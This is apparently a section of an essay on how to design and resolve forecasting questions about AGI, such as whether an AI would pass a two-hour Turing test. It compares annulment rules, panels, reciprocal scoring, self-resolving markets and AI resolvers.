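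Annulment works better when paired with a second question about whether anyone will hold the test. In the earlier example, the chance of a test was 26%, and the chance of a pass if one was held was 92%. Multiplying them gives the 24% chance that a system would take the test and pass. Readers who see both forecasts can tell that the main obstacle is the lack of a test, which they couldn't tell from the 24% alone. But they still can't see the forecaster's 80% chance that a capable system exists, because the 92% applies only to systems that somebody chose to test.

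### Panels, surveys and announcements

The panel in the redraft acts only if no one conducts the test, but a question writer could leave out the test and have a panel decide from the start. A resolution council with a fixed date can always give an answer, provided its members vote. The question then measures what those people believe on that date. If they expect to defend their votes in public, they may wait for a dramatic demonstration before voting yes, even if they privately think AI is already good enough.

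Surveying more people makes the result depend less on a few of them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about whether an "aligned" AGI, roughly one that does what people intend, will exist by 2070. The question combines scores on hard questions and programming with tests of alignment and surveys of whether experts believe the system is aligned. The surveys help assess alignment, which is harder to test than the other skills. Somebody still has to run them, but that is much easier than organising a two-hour interrogation.

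Questions can also depend on an organisation's announcement, as Manifold's market on Kurzweil's bet does. An announcement is usually easy to check, but forecasters then have to predict partly how the organisation will behave. If a question resolves when a developer announces that it has built AGI, a cautious company could have a qualifying system for years without announcing it, and a company looking for investors could announce too early. The two Metaculus bundle questions have the same weakness where they rely on a developer's statement, although that statement must address a list of criteria.

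### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some methods let forecasters earn a score without anyone deciding what happened. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed one that could be applied to an untested AI system as follows:

1. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two separate teams.
2. The organiser asks how likely it is that a particular model would pass a two-hour Turing test.
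3. Each forecaster predicts the *median* answer of the other team.
4. The organiser pays larger prizes to forecasters whose predictions were closer to that median.

The organiser can pay the prizes as soon as everyone has answered. Whether forecasters answer honestly depends on what they expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without doing any work, copy 100 million from a quick search, or do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer.

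Suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and everyone believes that careful research leads to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then match Anna's number only by doing the research too. The method therefore needs forecasters who have a reputation for effort and who expect careful people to agree.

A simple version of the mathematics shows what happens when that expectation fails. Let θ be the true value, f a forecaster's answer and f̄ the average answer of the others. The forecaster wants to make

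α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)²

as small as possible, where α is how much they care about the truth and π is how much they care about the prize. Their best answer is a weighted average of what they expect θ and f̄ to be:

f = (αE[θ] + πE[f̄]) / (α + π)

If the forecaster thinks the others are unbiased, both expectations are the same and an honest answer is best. If they expect the others to be wrong by b, their best answer shifts by πb/(α + π). When the prize (π) is large and their concern for the truth (α) is small, the shift is nearly b.

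Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. One group could win money for being close to the true values, a second for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the lottery group. On another measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first but better than the lottery group.

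So people can make good forecasts while trying to predict other people's forecasts, at least when those others are good at the subject. A later paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock), recommends the method for long-range questions that are hard to score objectively. But it's much less certain that the method would work for AGI, because even the best forecasters have kept underestimating AI. For example, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it then solved one.

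If reciprocal scoring had applied to that question, a forecaster who privately put the probability at 50% but expected the other team's median to be 5% would have done best to enter 5%. The teams would have agreed closely and received good scores for an inaccurate forecast, which ordinary scoring would eventually have penalized.

Private information causes a similar problem. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. That works for an obscure article, but not for a laboratory's unreleased model, which outsiders may have no chance of discovering. A forecaster who knew about the model would score better by ignoring it when predicting the other team's forecast.

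### Markets that settle themselves

In reciprocal scoring, the two teams forecast separately. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people forecast in sequence, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. The last forecaster has the most information, and their forecast takes the place of the missing outcome.

The market has a fixed chance of ending after each forecast. If the chance is 5%, it will last for 20 forecasts on average. When it ends, the last few people receive a flat fee, and everybody else's payment depends on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one. If the previous forecast was p, yours is q and the final one is r, your payment is proportional to

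r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For example, if you move the forecast from 40% to 60% and the final forecast is 70%, you score about +0.16. If the final forecast is 30%, you lose the same amount. Anyone who repeats the previous forecast scores zero, so a crowd of people copying each other gains nothing.

The flat fee discourages people from trying to mislead the final forecaster. Someone near the end could strongly influence the last forecast, so the market pays them a fixed amount instead of scoring them against it. Someone earlier has less influence because several people with their own information will forecast after them. If the market has a 5% chance of ending after each forecast and pays the last five people a flat fee, each forecaster has about a 23% chance of being one of those five and doesn't know at the time whether they are.

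Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs, and know this about each other. It also assumes that their pieces of evidence are independent once you know the true answer. The independence assumption is a problem for AGI forecasts because many forecasters read the same announcements, benchmark results and blog posts. If twenty forecasters have all seen the same misleading demonstration, the twentieth doesn't correct for it just by seeing the other nineteen forecasts.

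The result is theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that experiments with related methods have been limited and had mixed results. An organiser could make the method more likely to work by running the market over several years, so that later forecasters also see new evidence about AI, although the last forecast still wouldn't be a test result if nobody ran a Turing test in those years.

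### AI systems as resolvers

AI systems can already do much of a resolver's ordinary research. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and later resolve them. Three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and an agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 gave another opinion if the three disagreed.

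An experienced forecaster then checked 100 of the resolutions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four mistakes. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. That is accurate enough to be useful for routine questions, where most answers are on the web.

The mistakes are more worrying when a test is missing. The human checker thought three of the 100 questions needed annulling, all because the required data wasn't available. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and in the other two the named sources didn't publish the figures. The AI system annulled one and resolved the other two as Yes or No. Across all 1,499 questions, the Gemini agents alone wouldn't have annulled any. They tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the question allowed that source.

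Three cases are too few to give a reliable error rate for missing data, but this mistake is a particular concern with a Turing test. An agent looking for a two-hour expert test would find dozens of articles announcing that AI has passed "the Turing test", nearly all about five-minute chats. A resolver should therefore have to link to the report of the required test, or say that there is none if it can't find one.

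AI may be better at interpreting evidence once people have gathered it. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that advanced language models with controlled access to public information closely matched the final rulings in disputed Polymarket cases, although token holders had voted on those rulings, so they weren't necessarily correct. The models couldn't reliably predict disputes from the rules alone, because disputes tended to come from later events such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes using language models as a step between automatic settlement and human arbitration, with people handling the ambiguous cases.

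An AI resolver could remove one of the main burdens on Metaculus administrators by reading 20 hours of Turing test transcripts in minutes, but only if someone has held the test. More research can find a report that people overlooked, but it can't show how a conversation that never took place would have gone.

AI could still estimate the chance that a model would pass. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, so one could serve on a panel or make the last forecast in a self-resolving market. But whether a model would pass if tested is a conditional question, and about a year earlier AI systems had done significantly worse on those. They have also underestimated AI progress, as humans have, so adding them to a panel wouldn't necessarily correct the panel's errors.

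### Choosing a design

The table applies these designs to the earlier example, in which a forecaster puts the chance that a capable system exists at 80%.

| Design | Best forecast | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed test of well-prepared systems | 80% | Money and a lot of organising |
| Test of one question drawn at random | 80% | Most forecasts never earn a score |
| No test means No | 24% | Ability and willingness to test are mixed together |
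| Annulled if there is no test | 92% | Capable systems are more likely to count |
| Panel on a fixed date | 80%, if the panel judges correctly | The answer is an opinion |
| Reciprocal scoring | The other team's expected median | Shared errors go unpunished |
| Self-resolving market | The expected final forecast | Shared errors, and strict assumptions |

AI resolvers aren't in the table because they can work with any design that needs a resolver, and the best forecast depends on the rule they apply.

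A platform that cannot pay for a test could ask one question that a panel resolves by judging whether AI has the ability, and another that resolves No unless somebody reports a pass. If the forecasts were 80% on the first and 24% on the second, readers would see that forecasters expected the ability to exist but doubted that anyone would demonstrate it.

It may also be better to ask about something that people already measure, such as revenue, which companies count whether or not forecasters need the figure. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight skilled forecasters how much the answers to various questions would change their views on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Kurzweil–Kapor question scored 0.27% of the maximum possible value, while a question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, scored 1.68%, about six times as much. Eight people is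 a small sample, and a question with little bearing on extinction could still help a lot in predicting when AGI will arrive.
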